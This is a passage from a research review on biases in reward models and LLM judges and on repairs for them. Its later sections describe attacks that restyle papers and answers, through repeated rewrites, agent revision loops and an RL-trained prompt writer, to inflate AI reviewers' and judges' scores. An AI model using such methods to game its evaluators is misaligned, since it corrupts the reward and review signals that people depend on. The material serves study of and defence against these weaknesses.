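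Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the planted bias carried over to policies. They used a reward model trained with added bold and list pairs to train a Llama model that had only been instruction-tuned. At the start, 0.4 percent of its answers contained bold type and 27 percent contained a list. One round of DPO on answers ranked by the reward model raised these figures to 4.2 and 44.8 percent. Repeating the process with new answers from the updated policy raised them to 26.9 and 55.6 percent, and reinforcement learning produced 22.7 and 46.9 percent. A policy that keeps generating new answers during training has more chances to learn which features the reward model scores highly.

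The planted pairs may not account for all of this rise, because the researchers did not repeat the longer training with a reward model that lacked them. In a related experiment with one round of DPO, even the reward model without planted pairs made a policy use more bold type and lists.

Best-of-N sampling had a smaller effect. Choosing the highest-scoring of 256 answers raised the share of answers with bold type from 42.8 to 51.9 percent and the share with lists from 57.1 to 64.4 percent. The earlier calculation for best-of-N predicts a modest increase.

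### Removing a bias through the training data

The most obvious fix is to delete comparisons that contain the unwanted feature. Zhang and colleagues tried this with bold type and lists, and the resulting reward model had almost no preference for either. But they had to delete 57 percent of the data, and the model's accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench fell from 83.1 to 75.5 percent.

Their alternative keeps all the data and splits the reward into a quality score and a format score, which together must predict the raters' choices. During training, a penalty pushes the correlation between the quality score and the amount of formatting towards zero, and encourages the format score to track that amount instead. The developers can then discard the format score.

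Penalizing the correlation between a pattern and the reward is hard when the pattern is rare. Many training batches contain no bold type, for example, so there is no correlation to measure. Zhang and colleagues grouped pairs by whether they contained the pattern and applied the penalty only where it appeared. The share of pairs in which bold type won fell from 89 to 50.5 percent, and the share for lists fell from 92.5 to 53 percent, with little change in accuracy on RewardBench. The method needs a feature that a program can count, so it is easier to use for bullet points than for flattery.

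Bharadwaj and colleagues instead added training examples. They took comparisons in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original winner as the preferred answer. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these new pairs per feature, in some cases mixed with a few hundred ordinary comparisons.

The average rate of disagreement with human majorities fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, and scores on RewardBench barely changed. However, disagreement clearly fell for only two of the five features, by 17 percentage points for jargon (95 percent confidence interval from 3 to 31) and by 23 points for vagueness (from 9 to 36). For length, it fell by 3 points, with a confidence interval from an 18-point decrease to an 11-point increase.

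Disagreement rose slightly for structure and agreeable tone, though by less than the margin of error. The method always adds the feature to the losing answer, so it trains a reward model to penalize the feature rather than ignore it. That makes sense for jargon, which the raters also disliked, but less so for structure, which they favored about as much as the reward models did.

Both repairs work only on biases that someone already knows about. *RewardExplainer* (2026) tries to remove this limit by training a model to propose explanations for a reward model's scores. It tests the explanations with altered answers and uses any biases it finds to produce new training data.

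### Removing a direction from the model's activations

Fein and colleagues repaired reward models without retraining them. Just before a reward model produces its score, it represents the whole text as a long list of numbers, its activations h. The researchers averaged these lists over a set of verbose answers and over a set of concise ones, then subtracted one average from the other. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction p that roughly corresponds to verbosity. They then replaced the activations of every new text with

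h − α(p · h)p,

where p · h measures how far the text's activations point in that direction and α sets how much of this to remove. With α = 1, none of it remains. If the final score is a weighted sum w · h, the repair lowers it by α(p · h)(w · p). The correction is large for texts that are strongly verbose by this measure, and it is zero if the reward model ignores the direction altogether.

The repair worked well for length. AllenAI-Llama-8B scored the verbose correct solution above the wrong one 75.5 percent of the time, up from 56.2 percent before the repair. DeBERTa's success rate with verbose solutions fell from 83.7 to 46.6 percent, as it should for a model that had only been rewarding length. Skywork-Llama-8B, which had the smallest bias of the newer models, improved by only 2 points, which could be chance.

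It worked even better for hedging. The average penalty for expressing doubt fell from 22.6 points to within 4 points of zero for every reward model. The repaired models also tended to prefer plain answers when they could identify the right one and hedged answers when they could not, though not consistently on every dataset.

Removing too much of the direction can destroy useful information. In a related test, the researchers labelled answers as "low", "medium" or "high" confidence and measured how strongly each reward model's preference for high confidence correlated with ranking the answer correctly. Full removal raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but reduced it for the two models based on Llama. Removing half of the direction gave better results for those two.

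Removing the position direction had less consistent effects. DeBERTa's variation on mathematics questions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points, while Skywork-Llama-8B's hardly changed on any of the multiple-choice datasets. Removing the length, position and hedging directions together only lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. These checks don't rule out that removing one bias strengthens another.

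Fein and colleagues also tested the length repair in best-of-N sampling, with 64 answers to each mathematics question. The repair brought the correlation between length and reward close to zero, and the share of correct answers chosen rose slightly, from 62.1 to 62.8 percent. The researchers didn't train policies against the repaired reward models, so the experiment shows how the repair affects which answers get selected, but not what a policy would learn.

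The same method failed for sycophancy. On one dataset, it reduced the rate at which Skywork-Qwen-8B followed a user's wrong suggestion from 36.5 to 16 percent. But on questions that the reward model had got wrong by itself, it also reduced the rate at which a correct suggestion helped, from 57 to 16.8 percent. For AllenAI-Llama-8B on mathematics questions, the method raised agreement with wrong suggestions from 75.6 to 88.7 percent and reduced the rate at which correct ones helped, from 96.3 to 27.6 percent.

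Fein and colleagues tried to train a simple classifier to tell from a reward model's activations whether the model was agreeing with a correct user or a mistaken one. The classifier scored between 0.49 and 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Both kinds of agreement look similar inside these reward models, so removing one direction from the activations removes both. The researchers expect the styles of particular language models to be hard to correct for in this way too, because style is mixed with content and no single direction captures it.

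## Controlled tests of language models as judges

Researchers test LLM judges with paired rewrites, as they do reward models, and report the results in two ways. One is the net preference, which is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the version with the feature minus the share in which it picks the version without it. The other is the reversal rate, the share of verdicts that change after a rewrite. The two measures can differ greatly. If lengthening an answer changes the verdict in its favor in 20 percent of cases and against it in another 20 percent, the judge has no net preference for length but a reversal rate of 40 percent.

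### Lists and markdown

Most tests of judges start from a list of suspected biases. *Auditing the Judge* (Koo, Jung and colleagues, 2026) starts from disagreements with people. The researchers collected 1,830 cases from five public datasets in which the human verdict was unanimous and the model's was different, and searched them automatically for features that might explain the difference. They then turned to cases where judge and people agreed, rewrote the answers to change one feature, and counted how often the judge's verdict reversed. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* gives the average rates:

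| Feature | Verdicts reversed (percent) |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive list | 28.6 |
| Focus on implementation | 19.6 |
| Professional tone | 15.4 |
| Technical jargon | 8.3 |
| Narrative structure | 7.9 |

Rewriting answers as comprehensive lists reversed 39.4 percent of GPT-4o's verdicts. The researchers also estimated how much each feature shifted a judge's verdicts and subtracted that amount, much as style control does for arena votes. This method needed no retraining and corrected about 31.8 percent of the shifts.

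These rates probably overstate the effect of presentation alone. A focus on implementation partly concerns content, and a comprehensive list may cover more points than the answer it replaces. A judge may also reverse a close verdict after any rewording. Every reversal moves the judge away from what people thought of the original pair, but people might also have judged the rewritten pair differently, since the raters in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment strongly preferred structure too.

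Soumik isolated formatting more strictly by using 50 pairs with the same content in markdown and in plain prose. Judges saw each pair in both orders and could call it a tie. The net preference for markdown was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B, but only 0.10 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o looks nearly neutral in this study and easily swayed in the other. The most likely reason is that a comprehensive list changes more than the markup, though reversals in opposite directions could also contribute.

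The preference for markdown depends heavily on the subject. On mathematics questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 picked the markdown version every time. On creative writing, Claude had no net preference and GPT-4o leaned towards plain prose (−0.45). Soumik suggests that headings and lists may make technical answers easier to read, in which case part of the preference is justified. The study used ten questions per subject and two human annotators, too few to measure how large that part is.

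The order of the answers mattered less. When Soumik showed the judges two identical answers, the net preference for either position was at most 0.04. This is an easy test, though, because a judge only has to notice that the answers match. On ordinary pairs, Soumik asked for each verdict twice, with the order swapped, and recorded a tie if the two verdicts conflicted. This raised GPT-4o's share of ties from 4 to 21 percent. Many individual verdicts therefore still depended on order or randomness, even though neither position was favoured overall.

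### Padding and completeness

In Soumik's padding test, three judges preferred the longer version: Llama 3.3 70B (0.44), Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.40) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.24). The scores for GPT-4o (−0.04) and Claude Sonnet 4 (−0.12) are differences of only two and six verdicts across 50 pairs, so they are better evidence that padding didn't help than that it hurt.

A second set of 25 pairs checked whether GPT-4o and Claude simply undervalue long answers. Soumik cut full answers of about 485 words to about 182, so the longer version was more complete. All five judges preferred the longer version in 88 to 100 percent of pairs. GPT-4o and Claude could evidently tell useful length from filler, at least in clear cases. The other three also recognised completeness but rewarded filler too, which makes them easier to exploit.

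*Auditing the Judge* measured the effect of length separately and, according to EconoTimes, found that changing it reversed 36.6 percent of GPT-4o's verdicts. GPT-4o could still have a net length preference near zero if the reversals went in both directions, or if some of the changes in length also changed how complete the answers were. The net preference matters more to someone trying to steer the judge, because if it is near zero, padding answers without knowing which way each verdict will move gains nothing on average.

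### Asking for the verdict differently

Soumik also compared nine ways of getting a verdict, including the plain prompt, scoring against a written rubric, reasoning step by step before deciding, asking twice with the order of the answers swapped, and taking a vote among several verdicts. A combined method used the rubric, the reasoning and the order swap. The table shows how often the judges' verdicts matched the reference labels on two benchmarks. MT-Bench has ordinary answers labelled by people, and LLMBar has pairs in which the worse answer is superficially attractive.

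| Judge | MT-Bench, plain | MT-Bench, combined | LLMBar, plain | LLMBar, combined | LLMBar, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 65.5 | 83.5 | 76.5 | 83.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 78.0 | 87.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 65.3 | 76.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 53.5 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 81.0 | 83.0 |

The combined method helped three judges on MT-Bench and hurt three on LLMBar, partly because of the rule that turns conflicting verdicts into ties. People called 24 percent of the MT-Bench pairs a tie, so extra ties are often correct there, but they are always wrong on LLMBar because every pair has a clear winner. Of the 20 comparisons with the plain prompt on MT-Bench, three remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing: the combined method for Claude and for Gemini 2.5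 Flash, and step-by-step reasoning for Claude.

The combined method raised Claude's agreement with people on MT-Bench by 11.5 points, but it also raised Claude's net preference for markdown from 0.68 to 0.73. Claude's preference for padded answers rose from −0.12 to 0.14, and GPT-4o's from −0.04 to 0.28. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the preference for markdown to 0.49 for Claude and 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but raised GPT-4o's preference for padding to 0.26. Perhaps longer answers give a judge more to praise when it has to write about depth and completeness. If the people who labelled MT-Bench also favoured longer answers, becoming more biased could itself raise a judge's agreement with them.

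### Confident and hedged wording

A single hedging phrase had a large effect on reward models, which raises the question of whether hedging counts against an answer as much with an LLM judge. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) runs a hard version of this test on questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. In some pairs, the wrong answer uses phrases such as "It is definitively established that", while the right answer uses phrases such as "It is possible that". Other pairs give the wrong answer invented citations, or format it with equations and step headings and leave the right answer plain.

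When a judge picks a confidently worded wrong answer, the wording may have swayed it, or it may have learned the misconception behind that answer. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter has to show the judge both answers in neutral wording first, and count only the pairs it gets right. Fein and colleagues took a similar precaution with reward models.

Correlations are easier to collect than controlled tests but are weaker evidence about the effect of wording. *JudgeProfile* (2026) lists dozens of traits of answers and how well each predicts a judge's choice. Judges tend to choose the more assertive answer, and assertiveness predicts their choice with 64.9 percent accuracy. But they also tend to choose the answer with more qualification, which sounds like the opposite trait and predicts their choice almost as well (64.6 percent). The same is true, with lower accuracy, of answers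 that acknowledge limitations (58.5 percent), are cautiously framed (57.5 percent), use more formatting (61.2 percent) or are more verbose (58.7 percent).

If judges preferred confidence itself, hedging should be a disadvantage. The more natural reading is that judges prefer fuller answers, which are more careful and contain both firm claims and qualifications. These figures don't show whether an applicant would benefit from deleting "I think".

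### Judges and their own answers

Self-preference is harder to test than a preference for markdown, because a model that picks its own answer may be right. Chen and colleagues therefore compared each judge's choices with those of a panel of other models. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, instead matched the answers for quality. They had 20 models answer 100 questions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10. They treated two answers as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points.

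Each model then judged its own answers against equally good ones by other models, seeing every pair in both orders. The researchers measured how often it chose its own answer both times, then subtracted a baseline, which was how often it chose a designated answer both times when neither answer was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74.1 percent of matched pairs against a baseline of 43.4 percent, a self-preference of about 31 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3 percent against a baseline of 42.2 percent, a self-preference of about −23 points.

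Eight of the 20 models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed little preference either way. Only 13 of the models picked the better answer at least 80 percent of the time when the scores differed by 2.5 points or more. Of these, six favoured their own answers by more than 8 points, four favoured others' by more than 8 points, and three fell in between. Capable judges can therefore still be biased, but not always towards their own answers.

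Subtracting the baseline, as the paper defines it, does not remove a judge's general preference for a style or for length, although the paper argues that it does. The baseline counts each pair of other models' answers twice, once with each answer as the designated one. When the judge gives the same verdict in both orders, exactly one of those two counts is a success. The baseline is therefore always half the share of consistent verdicts, whatever the judge prefers. A judge that always picks the longer answer and also writes the longest answers would choose its own text in 100 percent of pairs, against a baseline of 50 percent, and would score 50 points without recognising anything as its own.

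The scores measure whose answers a judge favours at a given level of quality, but not why. Claude Sonnet 4.5 might favour other models' answers because they aren't its own, or because they more often use a style it likes. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro may have stylistic biases of their own, so some pairs matched as equal in quality may not be. Three human experts sorted a deliberately difficult sample of answers into groups of similar quality, and their groups agreed with the automatic method on 79.8 percent of pairs.

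Restyling the answers tests more directly whether style is responsible. Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in a pair in the same "attractive" style. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B had chosen its own answers more often than the panel chose them, and the rewriting reduced this gap from 18.7 to 7.2 points. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the gap fell from 3.3 to 1.4. This suggests that surface style accounted for more than half of the small model's self-preference, although rewriting may also have evened out real differences in clarity. The bias can't have come from the models' own preference training, because these base models had none.

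A judge may also favour text from models that work the way it does. Most language models write one token after another, while diffusion language models fill in and refine many tokens at once. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) tested three judges of each kind, using the other judges' verdicts as the standard of quality for each one. Two of the six marked down answers from their own kind of model, again the opposite of self-preference.

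### Adverts, abstracts and job applications

Many people whose text is judged by an LLM are competing against human writing, so a general preference for model-written text would matter more to them than a judge's preference for its own text. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested for this general preference with 109 product adverts, 100 scientific abstracts and 250 film summaries, all written by people. Language models wrote a competing version of each, and the same model or a different one chose which product, paper or film to recommend. Every pair appeared in both orders.

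Because the models may simply have written better, the researchers also asked people to choose without knowing who had written what. The table shows the percentage of choices that went to the model-written version.

| Item | Writer | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | GPT-4 | 36 | 89 |
| Paper | GPT-4 | 61 | 78 |
| Film | GPT-4 | 58 | 70 |
| Product | GPT-3.5 | 29 | 66 |
| Paper | GPT-3.5 | 49 | 60 |
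| Film | GPT-3.5 | 57 | 56 |

The gap between human and model preferences is largest for adverts. People mostly preferred the human-written ones, and models overwhelmingly preferred GPT-4's. For papers and films, people often liked GPT-4's versions too, so quality may explain much of the models' preference. The human baseline comes from only 13 research assistants, six for each kind of item, and Laurito and colleagues call it preliminary. Content also varied, because the models wrote their adverts from a list of the product's features but their film summaries from only the title and year.

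*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) kept the underlying facts more nearly constant. The researchers took 2,245 CVs from before chatbots became widespread, removed the opening summary from each, and had nine models write a new one from the rest of the CV, asking for a length typical of the human summaries. Each model then saw only its own summary and the applicant's, and picked the one it judged stronger. Eight of the nine preferred their own.

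Xu and colleagues measure this preference by subtracting how often a model picked the other summary from how often it picked its own. After they controlled for length, tone, word types and overlap with the rest of the CV, the difference was between 67 and 82 percentage points for the larger models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. An 82-point difference means the model chose its own summary about 91 percent of the time. The controls don't capture everything that makes a summary persuasive, such as which achievement comes first.

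A small check with human annotators addresses that gap. Three people judged each comparison, with 30 pairs apiece, and the models tended to pick their own summary even where the annotators preferred the applicant's. In another test, the models polished the existing summary instead of writing a new one, which is closer to what many applicants do. The preference was weaker overall but still very strong for some models.

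Comparing a model's own text with human text can't show whether the model favours itself or model-written text in general. Comparing summaries written by different models helps to separate the two preferences. GPT-4o chose DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own by 39 points. DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own to GPT-4o's by 28 points, but this shrank to 12 points after the controls. No model showed significant self-preference when the researchers used human judgements of quality. Most of the advantage over human writing therefore seems to come from a style that many models share, so an applicant may not need to guess which model the employer uses.

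To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. Each pool contained a human-written and a model-written CV for each of five candidates, and the judge picked four of the ten CVs. The model-written versions were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted, with the largest gaps in fields such as sales and accounting. Real applicants also differ in their qualifications, so style would have less influence on who is shortlisted.

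The paper tested two remedies. Telling the judge to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text reduced the difference from 82 to 61 points for GPT-4o and from 79 to 30 for Llama 3.3 70B. Adding the votes of two much smaller Llama models reduced it to 30 and 23 points, respectively. Two voters who flipped coins would also halve the difference, so the voting result is less impressive than it looks. One of the two models, Llama-3.2-3B, may be close to random, since it identified the clearly better answer 51 percent of the time in Yang and colleagues' test.

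### Results in the other direction

Some studies find that style influences models less than it influences people. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Wan, Wallace and Klein gave models disputed questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer, and web pages arguing for each answer. The models' conclusions depended heavily on how relevant a page was to the question. Features that people value, such as scientific references and a neutral tone, made little difference. This suggests that an authoritative style does not always persuade a model. However, the models were answering questions from evidence, not grading prose, and a model judge with no factual question to settle may give style more weight.

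*Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) compared minimal grammar corrections with freer, smoother rewrites. People chose the rewrite in 83.3 percent of the pairs on which they agreed, and LLM judges chose it in 66.7 percent. The percentages suggest there were only about a dozen pairs, too few to establish that judges are less drawn to rewrites than people are. They still illustrate why a human baseline matters, since without one the judges' 66.7 percent would have looked like a bias towards rewrites.

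### Older and newer judges

Most of the large effects come from models that developers have since replaced. Laurito and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024, Xu and colleagues tested the GPT-4o generation, and Soumik ran experiments between April and June 2025. Yang and colleagues tested models as recent as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, from late 2025. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* includes newer models such as Gemma 4, but most of these are small or fast models. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026.

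Some biases have changed between generations of models. In Laurito and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 chose the first of two film summaries 73 percent of the time, whereas Soumik's judges had almost no overall preference for a position. The effect of padding reversed between GPT-3.5 Turbo and the newer judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested. The bias towards elaborate presentation has lasted longer, and still misled the text-generating judges in *To Jev or Not to Jev*.

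## Attack experiments: restyling a text to raise its score

Someone who wants a better verdict can produce many versions of a text, have a model score each, and submit the one that scores highest. Several recent experiments simulate this strategy, mostly with scientific papers, because some conferences already use models to help with reviewing.

### Rewording only the abstract

In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the attacker change only the abstract, about 3.5 percent of a paper's text. Their main test used 80 rejected conference papers, half written by people and half by AI. A model proposed at least 20 new abstracts for each paper under each of three approaches: keeping the exact meaning, rewriting from a summary of the paper, and exaggerating the claims. A reviewer model rated the paper with each abstract,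 and the search kept the version with the highest average rating.

The researchers then compared eight reviews of the winning version with eight of the original. They counted an attack as successful if the average rating rose and a one-sided test gave p < 0.05. Taking the best of the three approaches, about 38 percent of attacks succeeded. Successful attacks raised the rating by an average of 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini. If failed attacks left ratings unchanged, the average gain across all papers was about 0.5 points with Gemini and 0.3 with GPT. The attack took about five minutes and cost about $1 per paper.

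In these tests the same model wrote the abstracts and reviewed the papers, so the 38 percent figure does not measure success against an unknown reviewer. Choosing the best of three results also makes a chance success more likely. If rewording had no effect, each approach would still pass the test up to 5 percent of the time, and at least one of the three would pass up to 14 percent of the time, which is well below 38 percent. The paper also reports a looser result, that the average rating rose for more than 60 percent of papers. This is much weaker evidence because, ignoring ties, the best of three new averages would beat the original's about three times in four by chance.

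The attack worked on more than 50 percent of papers that the reviewer model had first rated as clear rejections, but on fewer than 30 percent of borderline ones. The researchers conclude that AI reviewers' scores are especially unstable for papers they rate poorly. Regression to the mean could also explain the difference, because a paper whose first score was low by chance will usually score higher the next time, even if its text is unchanged.

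Results from *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) can be used to check this, because the study had models rewrite 120 papers in opposite directions. Among papers that GPT-5.5 had first given 1 to 3 points, GPT-5.5's rewrites gained 0.58 points when they presented the work's novelty more assertively and 0.50 when they presented it more cautiously. Papers with very high first scores tended to lose points either way. Most scores in this study come from a single review, so luck can affect them more than an average of eight reviews. Regression to the mean therefore probably explains part of the 50 percent figure, but not necessarily most of it.

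Results were weaker for 20 published papers from the journal *Nature Communications*, whose abstracts made up only about 1.5 percent of the text. Rewriting succeeded for four papers (20 percent) with Gemini 3 Flash and one (5 percent) with GPT 5.4 Mini. A test at the 5 percent level could produce one success in 20 by chance.

Successful attacks on conference papers raised ratings for soundness and contribution more than ratings for presentation, although the papers' experiments had not changed. The reviewer models evidently treated an author's description of the work as evidence of its quality.

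### Restyling the whole paper

In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) let an AI agent make much larger changes. It could revise a paper's argument, framing and discussion, but not its data, figures, equations or results. The agent read three reviews of each version and revised again, for up to eight rounds. An attack counted as a success if the average rating rose by at least one point out of ten. Across more than 500 recent preprints and three reviewer models, the attack succeeded 75.1 percent of the time and raised ratings by an average of 1.21 points, including failed attempts. The success rate was 87.0 percent with Claude Sonnet 4 as the reviewer, 79.8 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 58.4 percent with GPT-5-mini.

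Luck can explain only a little of this gain. Repeated reviews of the same paper had an average standard deviation of at most 0.28 points, so the average of three reviews has a standard error of about 0.16. The best of eight such averages would typically be about 0.23 points too high.

It is less clear that the agent changed only the presentation. Three people compared the original and revised versions of 30 papers without knowing which was which, and by their scores the scientific content was the same in only 20. On a scale where 2 means unchanged and 1 means partly different, the experimental set-up scored 1.93 and the main claims 0.97. The experiments stayed nearly the same, but what the papers said about them often changed. The three people did not judge which version was the better paper, and a careful human reviewer might have marked down a claim that went beyond its evidence.

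In one case, a reviewer model criticised a paper for using only two datasets. After the revised paper described them as "complementary data regimes", the model repeated the phrase as a strength and softened its criticism. Restyling gained praise more easily than it removed criticism. The strengths described in reviews grew in 86.1 percent of rounds, but the criticism became harsher in 31.6 percent.

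Most of the gain depended on repeated attempts. On a smaller set of papers, a single rewrite raised the average rating by 0.33 points with Sonnet 4 and 0.25 with Sonnet 4.5, while the full attack raised it by 1.53 and 1.02. An agent that made the same number of revisions but always used the same few kinds of change gained 0.90 and 0.55. That agent also lacked the full attack's rule for rejecting bad revisions, so the comparison does not show whether reading the reviews or rejecting bad revisions helped more.

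Li, Wang and colleagues' results suggest that reading the reviews adds little. Giving the rewriter a review of its first attempt helped no more than having it rewrite the paper again without one. Their rewriters did not search for high scores. Combining six changes expected to appeal to reviewers raised ratings by an average of 0.38 points with Claude Opus 4.8 as the rewriter and 0.03 with GPT-5.5. Simple rewrites also raised some scores in other studies, including *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) and *Review Arcade* (2026), where superficial edits improved the overall score of 36 percent of papers in one set-up.

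The separate changes had very different effects. Drawing more attention to favourable results raised ratings by 0.29 points, and playing them down lowered ratings by 0.30. Presenting the work's novelty more assertively raised ratings by 0.19, while presenting it more cautiously lowered them by 0.35. More sophisticated vocabulary raised ratings by only 0.02, so the showy words that Juzek and Ward studied would apparently do little to improve a score here. The penalty for caution resembles reward models' penalty for hedging, and it could hurt authors who aren't trying to manipulate anyone.

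A small average gain can still change decisions. When Opus 4.8 made all six changes, GPT-5.5's average rating rose by 0.09 points under the standard review instructions, but the share of papers it rated 6 (weak acceptance) or higher rose by 10.8 percentage points. Many papers are close to that threshold, so a slight increase lifts some of them over it.

### Restyling answers with 25 attempts

In *Turning Bias into Bugs*, Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026) attacked five judges grading chatbot answers. The attacker could see only the judge's score and had 25 attempts per answer. On each attempt, a helper model applied one of eight kinds of change that earlier studies had linked to biased verdicts. An algorithm estimated how much each kind would raise the score, and balanced repeating kinds that had worked against trying kinds whose effects were less certain.

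The researchers report success in more than 65 percent of cases and gains of 1 to 2 points on a 9-point scale. In one place they count any increase in the score as a success, but in the detailed results a single answer has to gain at least one point, and a pairwise verdict has to flip in the attacker's favour. By this stricter definition, the attack succeeded about 95 percent of the time with single answers and 65 to 79 percent in pairwise comparisons. It did about as well on factual questions as on matters of opinion.

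The most useful part of the study is its set of controls. One control rewrote the answer for clarity again and again, without the eight kinds of change. Another used the eight kinds but picked among them at random. In a test on reviewing scientific papers, the final scores were:

| Judge | Original | Repeated rewriting | Random restyling | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.67 | 6.84 | 7.31 | 7.63 |
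| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.28 | 6.59 | 7.18 | 7.44 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.01 | 6.37 | 6.43 | 6.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.90 | 8.17 | 8.34 | 8.38 |
| o3-mini | 7.43 | 7.53 | 7.53 | 7.67 |

With DeepSeek-R1, the learned attack gained 1.96 points. Repeated rewriting alone accounted for 1.17 of these, the eight kinds of change added 0.47, and learning which of them to use added 0.32. With o3-mini, none of these steps made much difference.

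An attacker would lose little by choosing changes at random, probably because the algorithm has too few attempts to learn much. It describes each answer with 384 numbers and fits a separate prediction for each kind of change. As the paper describes it, the algorithm starts afresh with every question, so it tries each kind about three times. The paper proves a limit on how far the algorithm can fall short of the best choices, but after only 25 attempts that limit is far too loose to guarantee anything.

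The paper-review test is also hard to interpret. The main text presents it as a way for authors to inflate their own papers' scores, but the appendix describes restyling an initial review of each paper. If the appendix is right, the table is better evidence of how judges grade reviews than of how they grade papers.

### Luck and the best of many scores

The table shows the highest score each method found, and these scores are too high if a judge's scores vary by chance. If a judge's scores for the same text had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of 25 would be about one point above the average. Repeated rewriting with DeepSeek-R1 gained only a little more than one point.

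The experiment lacks a simple control, which is to score the original 25 times and keep the best result. Without it, it is unclear how much of the rise from 5.67 to 6.84 is real. All three methods benefit from keeping the luckiest score, so this is less of a problem for the differences between them, though methods that make more varied changes can benefit more because their scores span a wider range. Fresh reviews of the winning version, like those that Li, Zhang and colleagues collected, remove the problem.

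Luck is unlikely to explain all of the attacks' success, since random restyling succeeded far more often than a single rewrite, although the single rewrite had only one attempt. On factual questions from AlpacaEval, random restyling flipped 64.7 percent of pairwise verdicts and the learned attack 69.5 percent, while one general rewrite flipped 32.7 percent. Standard style control left the attacked answers' average lead on AlpacaEval unchanged at 2.19 points.

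### Whether the text had become better

A judge should raise its score if a change makes an answer better. Yang, Hooi and colleagues tried to rule out such improvements by checking that the meaning had not changed. GPT-5 rated the similarity of answers before and after each kind of change on a scale from −1 to 1, and a smaller model compared the original answers with the final ones. Both gave high ratings overall. Neither check involved people, and two texts can have much the same meaning even if one is clearer or more complete.

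Some of the changes added content. One added an invented reference, and GPT-5 rated the similarity of these answers at only 0.72. A fake reference makes an answer worse, so any gain from it is still a failure of the judge, but it isn't evidence that the judge favours a style. Length may also explain some of the gains, because longer versions tended to score higher with all five judges and the study didn't compare equally long answers that differed only in style.

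The researchers also had a model rewrite both the original and the attacked answers to remove stylistic elements. On AlpacaEval, the attacked answers' lead in single-answer scores shrank from 2.20 points to 0.38, and on Arena-Hard, another benchmark, from 2.41 to 0.06. If the attacked answers had contained much better information, more of their lead should have survived. But the rewriting could also have removed useful additions, and some of the original lead may have been luck that disappeared when the judge scored the answers again.

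Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, avoid most of these problems. They trained a small language model to write instructions for a second model, which then answered the user's question. The small model's reward was the score from 1 to 10 that a judge, Cohere's Command R+, gave the answer. As with the penalised objective for RLHF, the solution to the training objective is an exponential tilt of the starting model, here with the judge's score as the reward.

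The test used new questions and averaged five runs, with no search for high scores, so the results do not depend on keeping the luckiest attempt. The judge's average score for answers by Command R7B rose from 7.29 to 7.93. Larger models that already scored well gained less: Command R rose from 7.83 to 8.18 and Llama 3.1 70B from 8.06 to 8.22. Padding the finished answers raised Command R7B's score only from 7.29 to 7.31, and lowered it from 6.40 to 5.61 when GPT-4o mini was the judge.

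Expert raters who did not know which answers came from the attack gave Command R7B's ordinary answers an average of 6.22 out of 10 and the attacked ones 6.24. Across all the models tested, 45.9 percent of final answers to mathematics and reasoning questions were correct without the attack and 44.2 percent with it. But the attacked answers set out their reasoning more neatly, in separate paragraphs with explanatory headings, and the researchers suggest that this layout alone may have raised the scores for such questions.

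This is the best evidence that an attack can raise a judge's score without improving the answers, though it doesn't exclude a modest improvement. Each version received 240 human ratings. If the ratings had a standard deviation of about 2.75 points, the difference between the averages would have a margin of error of about half a point, not much less than the 0.64-point increase in the judge's score. Accuracy is a more reliable check, but it covers only questions with a definite answer.

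The attack was also hard to spot. People who knew about the possible attacks flagged 14 percent of the attacked answers as manipulated and 12 percent of the untouched ones.

### Attacking a judge that the attacker does not know

An author seldom knows which model will assess a paper or what instructions the model will have. How useful an attack is in practice therefore depends on transfer, which is whether a text tuned to one judge also scores better with another.

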